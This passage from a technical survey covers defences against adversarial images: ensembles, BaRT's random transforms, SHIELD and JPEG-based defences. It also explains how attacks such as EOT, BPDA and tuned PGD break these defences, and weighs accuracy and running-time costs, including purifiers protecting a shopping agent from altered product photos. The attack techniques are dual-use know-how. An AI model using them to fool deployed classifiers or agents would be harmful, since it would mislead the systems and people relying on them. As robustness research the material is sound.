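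Liao and colleagues found that PGD examples built against one member of a 14-member ensemble fooled another member 59.71% of the time on average. Attacking a single member reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average, and to about 16% when they chose the most useful member to attack. C&W examples hardly transferred between members, but combining the C&W perturbations for all members reduced the ensemble's accuracy to between 52% and 72% with the most effective way of combining them.

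They then varied the number of irreversible members. The attacker here was static and had built the examples on an ordinary network outside the ensemble. The table shows accuracy under FGSM with a majority vote.

| Ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 14 reversible members | 69.4% |
| 14 irreversible members | 76.1% |
| 28 irreversible members | 76.3% |
| 42 irreversible members | 75.8% |
| 56 irreversible members | 77.8% |

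Irreversible transformations help somewhat, but quadrupling their number raises accuracy by less than two points. Under PGD, accuracy stayed at around 50% regardless of the number of members. These figures are upper bounds because Liao and colleagues did not try BPDA. They considered it impossible to carry a perturbation back through an irreversible transformation, but BPDA lets an attacker do this approximately.

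Meng and colleagues found that errors usually fell as they added members, while Liao and colleagues found almost no change beyond 14 members. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the first few members. Meng and colleagues' ensembles of four or more members matched or beat adversarial training.

A broader comparison from 2019 also found no overall gain from combining defences, although ensembles did raise the lower bound on how well individual defences performed. Xiang Ling, Shouling Ji and colleagues ran the comparison on DEEPSEC, a platform they built with 16 attacks and 13 defences. Nicholas Carlini criticised DEEPSEC in detail the same year, objecting that it used only attacks built against undefended models, that some of its attacks and defences contained programming errors, and that it averaged results over attacks instead of reporting the most damaging one.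 Averaging is a poor way to judge an ensemble, since the main reason to combine defences is to cover the attacks that each one handles badly.

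## Drawing a random sequence of transforms for each input

A defender can draw the stages and their order at random for each image instead of running fixed filters side by side. The best-known defence of this kind is BaRT, which Raff, Sylvester and colleagues proposed in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2019). They hoped that combining many weak stages at random would make one strong defence.

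### How BaRT builds a pipeline

BaRT has 25 transforms in ten groups. Five groups have a single member: colour rounding, JPEG compression, a swirl that twists part of the picture, added noise, and a random change to the picture's frequencies. The other five each contain several related transforms, for zooming, colour, contrast, conversion to grey and denoising. The denoising group includes the Gaussian, mean, median and bilateral filters.

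For each image, the defence takes these steps:

1. It draws $k$ of the ten groups at random, without repeats.
2. It picks one transform from each of these groups.
3. It draws a random strength for each transform, such as a JPEG quality between 55 and 95 or a Gaussian blur with a width between 0.1 and 3 pixels.
4. It applies the $k$ transforms in random order and passes the result to a classifier fine-tuned on images transformed in the same way.

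Raff and colleagues set the range of strengths for each transform by eye, adjusting it so that they could still reliably tell what ten training images showed.

### Why the number of sequences says little

With $k = 5$, the number of ordered choices of groups is

$$10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 = 30{,}240 .$$

Counting the individual transforms within the groups raises this to about 1.5 million, and the random strengths add endless further variations.

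The number of possible sequences matters little because an attacker doesn't need to guess the exact one. A perturbation that survives one sequence usually survives similar ones too. Swapping two filters or changing the JPEG quality from 80 to 85 makes little difference, and many sequences contain filters that remove the same kind of detail.

An attacker using EOT needs a good estimate of the average gradient over all sequences. With $n$ random draws, the error of that estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, whether there are a hundred possible sequences or a billion. The error also depends on how much the gradients differ between draws.

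Random rotation is an extreme example because there are infinitely many possible angles. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) rotated each ImageNet picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. A 50-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 succeeded on every image, even though it used only one random rotation per step.

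### The original results

NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a blog post about the same work, gives the main results on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five most probable labels. The attack was PGD with EOT, using BPDA to approximate gradients through the transforms.

| Network | Clean, Top-1 | Clean, Top-5 | Attacked, Top-1 | Attacked, Top-5 |
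|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 76% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, BaRT with 5 transforms | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, BaRT with 10 transforms | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |

The researchers could defeat each transform 100% of the time when it was used alone. With ten transforms, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label never succeeded.

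The claim that BaRT is 24 times better than earlier defences comes from comparing 36% with 1.5%. This comparison favours BaRT because the adversarially trained network was trained against single-step FGSM, not PGD, and that network did better than BaRT under FGSM.

Raff and colleagues checked for gradient masking and believed they had ruled it out. To test their idea of why BaRT works, they then measured the cosine similarity between successive steps of the attack, using 1,000 images, 40 steps and 40 random draws per step. A value of 1 means two steps point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

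| Transforms drawn | Average absolute similarity of successive steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.016 |

They concluded that PGD finds no consistent direction because no single perturbation can work against so many different sequences. More steps barely helped the attack either. In a test with five transforms and ten draws per step, going from 40 steps to 520 lowered accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%.

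The same numbers also fit a less favourable explanation, in which a good direction exists but is hidden by noise. For 224×224 images in three colours, two random directions have an average absolute similarity of only about 0.002, so 0.016 is low but well above chance. If all the gradients share one fixed component and are otherwise random, a similarity of 0.016 between any two means that each has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the shared direction. Averaging 100 such gradients would raise this to about 0.79. An attack that combines gradients from earlier steps could therefore succeed where plain PGD makes little consistent progress.

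### Long sequences or many votes

Because BaRT draws its transforms at random, the same network can classify several differently transformed copies of an image and combine the answers. Raff and colleagues found that this could restore clean accuracy to that of the undefended network. With 13 copies and five transforms each, Top-5 accuracy under attack rose from 55.4% to 71.4%, but Top-1 accuracy did not improve.

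They also tested how best to divide a fixed number of transforms. Nine transforms could form one sequence of nine, three sequences of three, or nine copies of the input with one transform each. A single long sequence was generally best for Top-1 accuracy under attack, while several shorter ones did better on clean images and on Top-5 accuracy.

### An attack with better gradients

Chawin Sitawarin, Zachary Golan-Strieb and David Wagner re-examined BaRT in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. The original code was not available, so they rebuilt the defence and trained it on Imagenette, drawing ten transforms for each image.

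The original evaluation trained a small neural network to approximate each transform and used that network's gradients on the backward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this method with two others. The first passes the gradient back unchanged, as if every transform returned its input. The second uses the exact gradient of every differentiable transform and an approximating network only for the rest. All the attacks used EOT, 40 steps and a maximum perturbation of 16/255.

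| Gradient used by the attack | Nearly full BaRT | Differentiable transforms only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Unchanged gradient | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where available, imitation elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06% |

The imitation networks did worse than no imitation at all, probably in part because of their design. Each output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks cannot reproduce a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further. They were also trained on untransformed images, but in the attack they receive images that earlier transforms have already altered. In a chain of ten transforms, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

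More than half of BaRT's apparent robustness in this test therefore came from the attacker's poor gradients. The remaining 25.24% is only an upper bound, because the attack ran for just 40 steps.

### A tuned pool

BaRT's transforms and their strengths were chosen largely by guesswork, so its weakness did not prove that a better random pipeline would fail. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the strongest random pipeline they could before attacking it. They started from a pool of 33 transforms and replaced the rounding in JPEG and colour reduction with smooth approximations, so that every transform had a usable gradient.

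Each stage has a type, a strength and a chance of being skipped. If $\theta$ stands for all the random choices, the defence predicts

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(t(x;\theta))\big)\big],$$

which is the average of the class probabilities over many random sequences. In practice it used 20 sequences per image.

They tuned the strengths and probabilities by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose promising settings for the next. Each trial trained a new network and attacked it, and one search took about two days on two graphics processors. The final Imagenette defence had 18 kinds of transform and drew 14 of them for each copy of the image.

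The table shows accuracy under a standard EOT attack, AutoAttack with EOT, and the attack that Sitawarin and colleagues designed for random pipelines. The budget was 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| Standard EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

On Imagenette, the pipeline keeps almost none of its accuracy, although a defender who tested it only with the standard attack would believe it kept most of it.

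### How the new attack works

The attack starts from a result about noisy optimisation. If the gradient estimates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error after $T$ steps is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

The result holds for smooth, convex problems, which attacks on neural networks are not, but it suggests aiming for less noise. Once the second term dominates, halving the noise helps as much as taking four times as many steps.

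One way to reduce the noise is to change what the attack maximises. Standard EOT computes a loss for each random sequence and averages the losses. The usual loss gives a large gradient for sequences that the classifier already gets wrong and almost none for those it gets right with confidence, so a few sequences dominate the average. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the classifier's raw scores first. If $F_j$ is the average score for class $j$ and $y$ is the right class, their loss is

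$$L = \max_{j \neq y} F_j - F_y ,$$

the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. Apart from the choice of the best wrong class, every sequence now has the same weight.

They also halved the part of the gradient that flows through the network's main processing blocks, so that the shortcuts around those blocks contribute relatively more. This technique was already known to help perturbations transfer from one network to another. Here it helps a perturbation built on some random sequences of transforms work on others.

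The third change was to the optimiser. The attack keeps six running averages of past gradients, some with longer memories than others, and moves in the direction of their mean. Accuracy fell to 23% with this optimiser and the ordinary loss, but only to 51% with the new loss and the shortcut technique and no running averages. All three changes together brought it down to 6.34%, though it took more than a thousand steps to level off. These results support the idea that the gradients in BaRT's original evaluation shared a common direction, even though they were nearly unrelated to one another.

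Holding the order of the transforms fixed within each attack step also helped the attack, although it biases the gradient. For the standard EOT attack, this change alone lowered the measured gradient variance from 0.97 to 0.94 and accuracy from 70.79% to 51.44%. Every attack except the standard one held the order fixed, and the new loss with the shortcut technique left accuracy at 51.68% after 800 steps. Much of the gain that seems to come from the new loss may therefore come from the fixed order.

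### AutoAttack on random pipelines

AutoAttack did worse than the standard EOT attack on both datasets. It normally stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier misclassifies it, but with a random defence that mistake may have happened by chance.

The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences did no better. With 20 draws per step, it left 88.62% accuracy on the tuned Imagenette pipeline, almost the same as with no attack. Stalder and colleagues used the corresponding test on their adversarially trained networks, defended with noise and a bilateral filter. It lowered accuracy more than standard AutoAttack did, so it was probably not failing as badly there, but a small drop in accuracy under this test is weak evidence of robustness.

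### Which transforms help, and how many

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained pipelines that drew from only one group of transforms. They attacked these pipelines on Imagenette for 200 steps, with 20 draws per step.

| Transforms used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80.93% | 8.35% |
| Lossy compression | 83.56% | 3.56% |
| Geometric changes | 88.42% | 0.83% |
| Blur | 97.32% | 0.00% |
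| Edge detection | 97.64% | 0.00% |
| Colour changes | 94.40% | 0.00% |
| Stylisation, such as sharpening | 98.31% | 0.00% |

The groups that reduce clean accuracy the most also give the most protection, though that protection is weak. Sitawarin and colleagues expect a longer attack to bring the remaining results to zero too.

The tuned combination kept 59.61% accuracy under an attack with the same number of steps and draws but a different optimiser, far more than any single group kept. Under the full attack, its accuracy fell to 6.34%, no better than noise alone achieved against the shorter attack. Mixing the groups seems to have made adversarial examples much slower to find, but there is little sign that it made them rarer.

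When pipelines with different numbers of transforms were tuned separately on CIFAR-10, the longer ones generally had higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. In the BaRT results on ImageNet, by contrast, going from five transforms to ten apparently did not reduce clean accuracy.

### Adversarial training of the whole pipeline

Adversarial training might make a random pipeline stronger, but it needs a fresh attack on every batch of training images, so an attack that takes more than a thousand steps is too slow. Sitawarin and colleagues used 50 steps of their new attack, about five times the usual number.

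| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Random pipeline | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random pipeline, adversarially trained | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Standard adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

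TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions. On CIFAR-10, it beats the adversarially trained pipeline on both measures without any random transforms. On Imagenette, adversarial training of the pipeline barely helped, probably because 50 steps produce only weak adversarial examples and the network learns to resist only those.

The random pipeline raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack tested from 0% to 29.91%. But for roughly the same loss of clean accuracy, adversarial training alone gives at least 15 points more.

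### Random defences that need no special attack

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs EOT to defeat a random defence. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating published attacks with one random draw per step.

The original attack on Guo and colleagues' random cropping defence averaged gradients over 30 crops at each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradients in total, and succeeded on every image. Using one crop per step and a much smaller step size cut this to 1,000 gradients, with a 99.0% success rate. The number of gradients used against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image fell from 30,000 to 200 with no loss of success.

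Plain PGD works here because each step uses a new random draw. If the steps are small, their errors largely cancel over the course of the attack, so PGD implicitly averages over the randomness.

EOT becomes useful when the defence is more random. Gao and colleagues tested Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 128 levels, against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. For the same number of gradient computations, an attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8% of images, while an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3%.

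If PGD with a single random draw of the transforms per step already breaks a pipeline, the randomness has added almost no protection.

### Robustness and invariance

Stronger randomness creates another difficulty, because the classifier has to recognise the transformed images. A classifier is invariant to a set of random transforms if

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)$$

for every image $x$ and every random choice $\theta$. Fine-tuning on transformed images aims to bring the classifier close to this. But if the equation held exactly, the transforms would have no effect on the answer, and any adversarial example for the bare classifier would work just as well against the defended one.

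Gao and colleagues worked this out for a problem with a single input value. The inputs of the two classes are normally distributed around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier uses only the input's sign, and the attacker can shift an input by 1. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

The noise moves all the inputs to the right, so retraining moves the boundary from 0 to 1. The defender can then take a majority vote over many noisy copies, which removes the remaining effect of the noise and restores the original classifier exactly.

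*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* defines robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The figures in the first two columns come from its appendix. The last column is their product, which is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that stay correct | All inputs, right under attack |
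|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, old boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained boundary | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained boundary, many votes | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

As the classifier adapts to the noise, clean accuracy recovers and measured robustness falls back to its original level. Gao and colleagues prove that this trade-off always holds in their one-dimensional setting.

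In the last column, the noise doesn't increase the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. It only makes some previously correct answers wrong, mostly ones that the attacker would have changed anyway.

The exact tie depends on the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.5, the defence lowers accuracy. The classifier gets 69% of attacked inputs right without noise, 61% with noise and the old boundary, and 64% with noise and retraining. With a budget of 1.5, the noise helps, and the figures are 31%, 39% and 36%. An attacker that strong makes the undefended classifier wrong more often than right, so making its answers more random improves accuracy.

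### The trade-off on real images

Gao and colleagues then tested six of BaRT's transforms on Imagenette: noise, Gaussian blur, a median filter, the swirl, rounding of colours and changes to the picture's frequencies. The defence applied up to six of them in random order and took a vote over 500 transformed copies. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and used one random draw of transforms at each of its 200 steps.

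Before fine-tuning, the transforms interfered with the attack, but they also lowered clean accuracy. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Most of the robustness disappeared early in fine-tuning, before clean accuracy had recovered, so stopping partway would not have given a good compromise.

Adding more transforms did not always strengthen the defence. Gao and colleagues suggest that rounding the colours may weaken the effect of other transforms, though they did not measure this separately.

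They ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise alone. The attack aimed for one particular wrong label, again with a budget of 8/255.

| Noise (0-to-1 scale) | Clean, before tuning | Clean, after tuning | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
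| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning makes the attack more successful at every noise level, as the argument predicts. But any defender would still prefer the fine-tuned network, because the comparison makes the untuned networks look better than they are. With ten classes, a clean accuracy of 10.1% is about what guessing would give, and an attacker can hardly control the output of a classifier that barely responds to the image.

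After fine-tuning, stronger noise still lowers the attack's success rate, from 63.1% to 12.3%. The networks are therefore not fully invariant to the noise, and it still gives some protection, but clean accuracy falls as the noise gets stronger.

### Where the argument stops

The definition of invariance covers every possible image, including attacked ones, but a defender needs invariance only on clean images. An ideal random pipeline would change predictions only on adversarial images, which Gao and colleagues name as a goal for future defences. Their proof does not rule out such a pipeline for real images. However, their experiments suggest that with ordinary transforms, a network that learns to keep its predictions on clean images after they are transformed also does so on attacked images, which restores the attacker's advantage.

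They expect the same of DiffPure, since its added noise reduces invariance, which its denoiser then restores. They could not test this because attacking a single batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware. When Du, Hill and Cai attacked DiffPure with exact gradients on CIFAR-10, it kept 42% accuracy, well above the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network. A diffusion model pulls images towards natural ones instead of restoring exactly what it received, so it may treat clean and attacked images differently enough to avoid part of the trade-off.

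### Attackers who cannot compute gradients

All these attackers know the pool of transforms and can compute gradients through it. Other attackers can only submit images and see the outputs. Random transforms make those outputs vary between queries, so it is harder to tell whether a small change to the image has helped. Gao and colleagues accept that random pre-processing gives real protection when such an attacker has few queries. With more queries, the attacker may be able to work out which transforms are in use, build a copy of the pipeline and average over its random transforms.

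Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences, including BaRT, against adaptive black-box attacks, which they considered a gap in earlier testing. Against such attacks, the clean accuracy lost to a long sequence of transforms can outweigh the protection it gives. BaRT lowered Top-1 accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 76% to 65%. If a weak attack lowers the undefended network's accuracy by fewer than 11 points, that network is still more accurate under attack than BaRT is on clean images.

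## What each added stage costs and what retraining recovers

A defence that lowers clean accuracy by several points makes a system worse overall if attacks are rare. Each added stage also increases the running time for every input, attacked or not, and makes the pipeline harder to test.

### A break-even rule

Let $q$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Suppose a new stage lowers clean accuracy by $L$ points and raises robust accuracy by $G$ points. It then loses $(1-q)L$ on clean inputs and gains $qG$ on attacked ones, so overall accuracy rises when

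$$q > \frac{L}{L+G} .$$

The rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful. The table applies it to the CIFAR-10 networks that Stalder and colleagues trained with noise, a bilateral filter or both. Losses and gains are in percentage points.

| Change | Clean loss | Gain, L∞ | Pays above | Gain, EOT | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence to filter | 5.5 | 0.8 | 87% | 1.0 | 85% |
| No defence to noise | 6.0 | 25.3 | 19% | 11.8 | 34% |
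| No defence to both | 6.6 | 36.3 | 15% | 18.7 | 26% |
| Noise to both | 0.6 | 11.0 | 5% | 6.9 | 8% |
| Filter to both | 1.1 | 35.5 | 3% | 17.7 | 6% |

Under the EOT attack, the whole pipeline improves overall accuracy over the undefended network only if more than 26% of inputs are adversarial. For a defender who already uses noise, adding the filter raises it if more than 8% are adversarial, but that doesn't justify using the whole pipeline. If 15% of inputs are adversarial, overall accuracy is 60.6% with noise and the filter, 60.0% with noise alone and 63.4% with no defence, so the best choice is to use neither stage.

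A stronger attack raises both thresholds. Moving from the L∞ attack to the EOT attack raised the threshold for the whole pipeline from 15% to 26% and the threshold for adding the filter from 5% to 8%. If a better attack cut the pair's robust accuracy to 5%, the threshold for the whole pipeline would rise to 58%, because the undefended network's robust accuracy is already near zero and could barely fall further. The threshold for adding the filter is also uncertain because the clean loss of 0.6 points is smaller than the spread between training runs. If the true loss were 2 points, that threshold would be 22%.

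A successful attack may do more harm than an ordinary error. If it is $w$ times as harmful, $wG$ replaces $G$ in the formula. With $w = 10$, the whole pipeline reduces total harm when more than 3.4% of inputs are adversarial. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, $w$ has to be above about 350 for the pipeline to reduce total harm.

The threshold also depends on what the pair is compared with. The network with fast adversarial training was more accurate than noise and filter on both clean images and those attacked with EOT, so the pair gives lower overall accuracy whatever share of images is attacked. Compared with the same network, the pair is 3.1 points less accurate on clean images but 26.3 points more accurate under the C&W attack, so it gives higher overall accuracy when more than 11% of images are attacked that way.

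A defender can use the same rule to choose the strength of a single stage. Lin and colleagues tested a diffusion purifier against a static attacker on their simulated shop pages. They used several fixed noise levels, each expressed as a fraction of the diffusion model's full noise schedule.

| Noise level | Clean loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
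| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

Going from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a net benefit if more than 8% of pages are adversarial, while going from 0.2 to 0.3 does so only above 48%. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 makes both figures worse. With 60 attacked pages, the differences between the three higher levels are within the margin of error, but the large gain from 0.1 to 0.2 exceeds it.

### When clean losses add up

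On CIFAR-10, noise alone lowers clean accuracy by 6.0 points and the filter alone by 5.5, but together they lower it by only 6.6. This is more likely because their effects overlap than because the filter removes some of the noise, since a bilateral filter removes little noise this strong. The noise already hides the faint texture that the filter would remove, so the filter destroys less. Both stages probably also cause errors on many of the same images, namely those that the network could barely classify in the first place.

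Losses compound when one stage removes information that the model needs to make up for what another stage removed. In Belousov and colleagues' DINOv2 results, the model loses 9.0 points with rounding to three levels, 4.1 with blur, and 18.5 with rounding followed by blur, well above the sum of 13.1. Rounding removes the soft shading and leaves the model dependent on outlines, which the blur then softens. After two-level dithering, by contrast, the same blur restores the shading and cuts the loss from 67.4 points to 5.6.

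Applying a stage to only part of an image does not necessarily preserve accuracy. When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photographs on a shop page, they lost about as much clean accuracy as when they purified the whole page. Purifying everything except the photographs lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. The agent bases its choice on the photographs, and the attacker also alters them, so leaving them unpurified would avoid the accuracy loss but remove the protection.

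Few published studies seem to report clean accuracy after each added stage. One measurement comes from BaRT, where going from five random transforms to ten apparently did not reduce clean accuracy, though fine-tuning can make up for much of the accuracy that transforms remove.

### Retraining on compressed images

A network trained on ordinary photographs may rely on details that a filter removes, or treat the filter's artefacts as real features. Retraining on processed images teaches it to use the details that remain. Retraining can't recover information the filter has removed, and it requires access to the network's weights and training data, which pre-processing alone does not. It may also undo some of the robustness gained from pre-processing, as Gao and colleagues found when they fine-tuned networks on random transforms.

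*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) combined retraining with JPEG compression. A ResNet-50 was retrained separately for each of several JPEG qualities, and the final defence uses the four networks trained at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80. At test time, it picks one of these qualities at random for each 8×8 block of the image, and the four networks classify the compressed image by vote.

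The table gives accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The plain JPEG rows use the original network without retraining. Both attacks have a budget of 4 colour levels, and I-FGSM is the iterative version of FGSM.

| Defence | Clean | I-FGSM, static | FGSM, static |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59% | 7.49% | 18.40% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.23% | 57.86% | 46.66% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.32% | 61.47% | 50.53% |
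| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72% | 62.43% | 55.81% |
| SHIELD | 72.11% | 65.63% | 59.29% |

JPEG compression at quality 20 lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points. SHIELD recovers 4.4 of those points and is also more accurate under both attacks. However, much of the recovery may come from milder compression, because SHIELD's four quality levels average 50, and plain JPEG at quality 50 has slightly higher clean accuracy than SHIELD without any retraining. Das and colleagues also applied the random blocks to a larger model, ResNet-101, without retraining it. Its accuracy fell by 3.3 points, about the same as SHIELD's 3.5-point loss.

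At equal clean accuracy, SHIELD's advantage over plain JPEG is 4.2 points under I-FGSM and 8.8 under FGSM. Both figures come from attackers who built their perturbations on the original network and ignored the compression. Das and colleagues describe some of these attacks as black-box, but the attacker lacked only the retrained weights. They doubted that Shin and Song's attack with a differentiable JPEG would work against SHIELD's added randomness, and they mentioned BPDA as another possible way around JPEG. They tested neither. But an attacker can use EOT to average over random JPEG quality levels, and Athalye and colleagues had already broken JPEG defences with BPDA. SHIELD's robust accuracy could therefore be far lower under an adaptive attack.

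### Compression with noisy training

In *Countering Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Gao (2021) tried to recover all the accuracy lost to compression by adapting JPEG to neural networks instead of human eyes. Their version works directly on the red, green and blue channels because they found that the usual colour conversion removes features a network can use.

It also has only two step sizes for rounding. To choose between them, Zhang and Gao compared how much each of the 64 frequency patterns varies in clean images and in perturbations. Patterns that carry mostly image content get a step of 16, and patterns where perturbations are relatively strong get a step of 50. They chose the dividing line and the larger step by a search that required clean accuracy to fall by less than 1%.

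They then fine-tuned a chain of networks on increasingly compressed images with added Gaussian noise. The training loss was

$$J' = 0.9\,J(x) + 0.1\,J(x_q),$$

where $J(x)$ is the ordinary loss on a clean image and $J(x_q)$ the loss on its compressed, noisy version. The defence combines the predictions of five networks: the original and those tuned for qualities 90, 70, 50 and 30. One network would not have been enough, because the one tuned for quality 50 performed poorly on uncompressed photographs.

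| Test on ImageNet | No defence | JPEG, quality 75 | Zhang and Gao's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, clean | 65.4% | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| ResNet-50, static I-FGSM | 9.5% | 50.0% | 64.8% |
| Inception-v4, clean | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| Inception-v4, BPDA | 0% | 1% | 60% |

Clean accuracy recovers completely on both networks, and on ResNet-50 it is 1.1 points higher than the undefended network's. Averaging five networks usually improves accuracy even without a defence, so a fairer comparison would be with an average of five undefended networks. The baseline is also weak, about ten points below the 75.59% that Das and colleagues measured with the same architecture on the same validation set, so some of the recovery may come from further training.

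The static tests reveal little about how well the defence resists damaging perturbations, because their perturbations did no damage. Accuracy under I-FGSM with a budget of 2 colour levels was 68.0%, higher than the 66.5% on clean images.

The 60% under BPDA is an upper bound, because Zhang and Gao describe no attack on the five networks' combined prediction, which would be the most obvious adaptation. They argue that BPDA would have to find one smooth stand-in for five different compression steps, but an attacker can use a separate stand-in for each branch and average the gradients. If the compression is mild, treating each step's output as equal to its input may also work for all five.

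Zhang and Gao separately compared noisy training with fast adversarial training, using a PGD attack with a budget of 4 colour levels and ten restarts. Fast adversarial training reached 55.45% clean and 30.18% robust accuracy after 12.1 hours, while noisy training reached 64.02% and 28.40% after 11.5 hours. By the break-even rule, the adversarially trained network would be better only if more than 83% of inputs were adversarial. The robust accuracy from noisy training would be remarkable for a network trained without adversarial examples, but Zhang and Gao do not say whether the attack took its gradients through the compression.

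### Running time

Stages in series add their running times, while parallel filters also multiply the model's. If $t_i$ is the time for stage $i$, $m$ the time for the model and $n$ the number of random draws, a randomised pipeline takes

$$n\,(t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_k + m).$$

Das and colleagues timed simple filters on an ordinary desktop processor. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NIC-RobustBench*, timed defences for neural image compressors on an A100 data-centre graphics card. Lin and colleagues timed purifiers on the newer H100. The desktop timings were for 50,000 images, so the table converts them to times per image.

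| Stage | Image size | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 80 | 299×299 | Desktop processor | 2 ms |
| 3×3 median filter | 299×299 | Desktop processor | About 30 ms |
| Total variation denoising | 299×299 | Desktop processor | About 47 ms |
| Random rotation | 768×512 | A100 | 4 ms |
| MPRNet, a restoration network | 768×512 | A100 | 52 ms |
| DiffPure | 768×512 | A100 | 307 ms |
| Divide-and-Conquer purifier, 4 steps | 960×540 | H100 | 1.05 s |
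| Divide-and-Conquer purifier, 200 steps | 960×540 | H100 | 45.57 s |

The timings come from different hardware and image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful. JPEG compression adds almost no time to a pipeline, while a diffusion purifier can take longer than everything else combined. The purifier's running time depends mostly on the number of denoising steps. Lin and colleagues cut the steps from 200 to four and found the same 3.0-point loss in clean accuracy on shop pages and nearly the same robust accuracy against static attackers.

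Software also makes a large difference. *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*, by Liu, DiValentin and colleagues, reports 80 ms for JPEG on a 299×299 image, about 37 times the figure from Das and colleagues. It reports 13 ms for colour reduction, 46 ms for a swirl and 138 ms for all three in sequence. The last figure equals the sum of the three separate times to the last digit printed in the paper, so it may have been calculated instead of measured.

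For the shop agent, JPEG at quality 60 and the four-step purifier each lower clean accuracy by 3.0 points, but the purifier keeps far more accuracy under the adaptive attack. The purifier is therefore the better choice whatever share of inputs is attacked, unless it runs too slowly to use.

### Paying for many random draws

Random stages can make the pipeline label the same image differently on different draws, and a majority vote over several draws can recover some of the accuracy that a single draw loses. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each draw independently gives the right one with probability 0.7. A majority of five draws is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. If a single draw is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five lowers this to 32%. Voting therefore helps with images that the pipeline usually gets right and hurts with those it usually gets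 wrong. Once the vote's result is nearly certain for most images, further draws change little.

Lin and colleagues found that, on questions about photographs containing text, a single purification with the four-step purifier lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points on average. A vote over 20 purified copies reduced the loss to 4.0 points. Each purification takes 1.41 seconds on these photographs, so 20 take 28 seconds if run one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but needs the same amount of computation. The 200-step version takes 63.70 seconds per purification, or 21 minutes for 20.

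SHIELD makes the same trade-off with less computation, taking four votes per image and reaching 72.11% clean accuracy. Das and colleagues also tried an ensemble of eight retrained networks, each of which voted on eight compressed copies of the image. The 64 votes raised clean accuracy to 73.90%, recovering about half of what SHIELD had lost, but accuracy under static FGSM rose by less than a point, from 59.29% to 60.13%.

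### The effort of testing a stack

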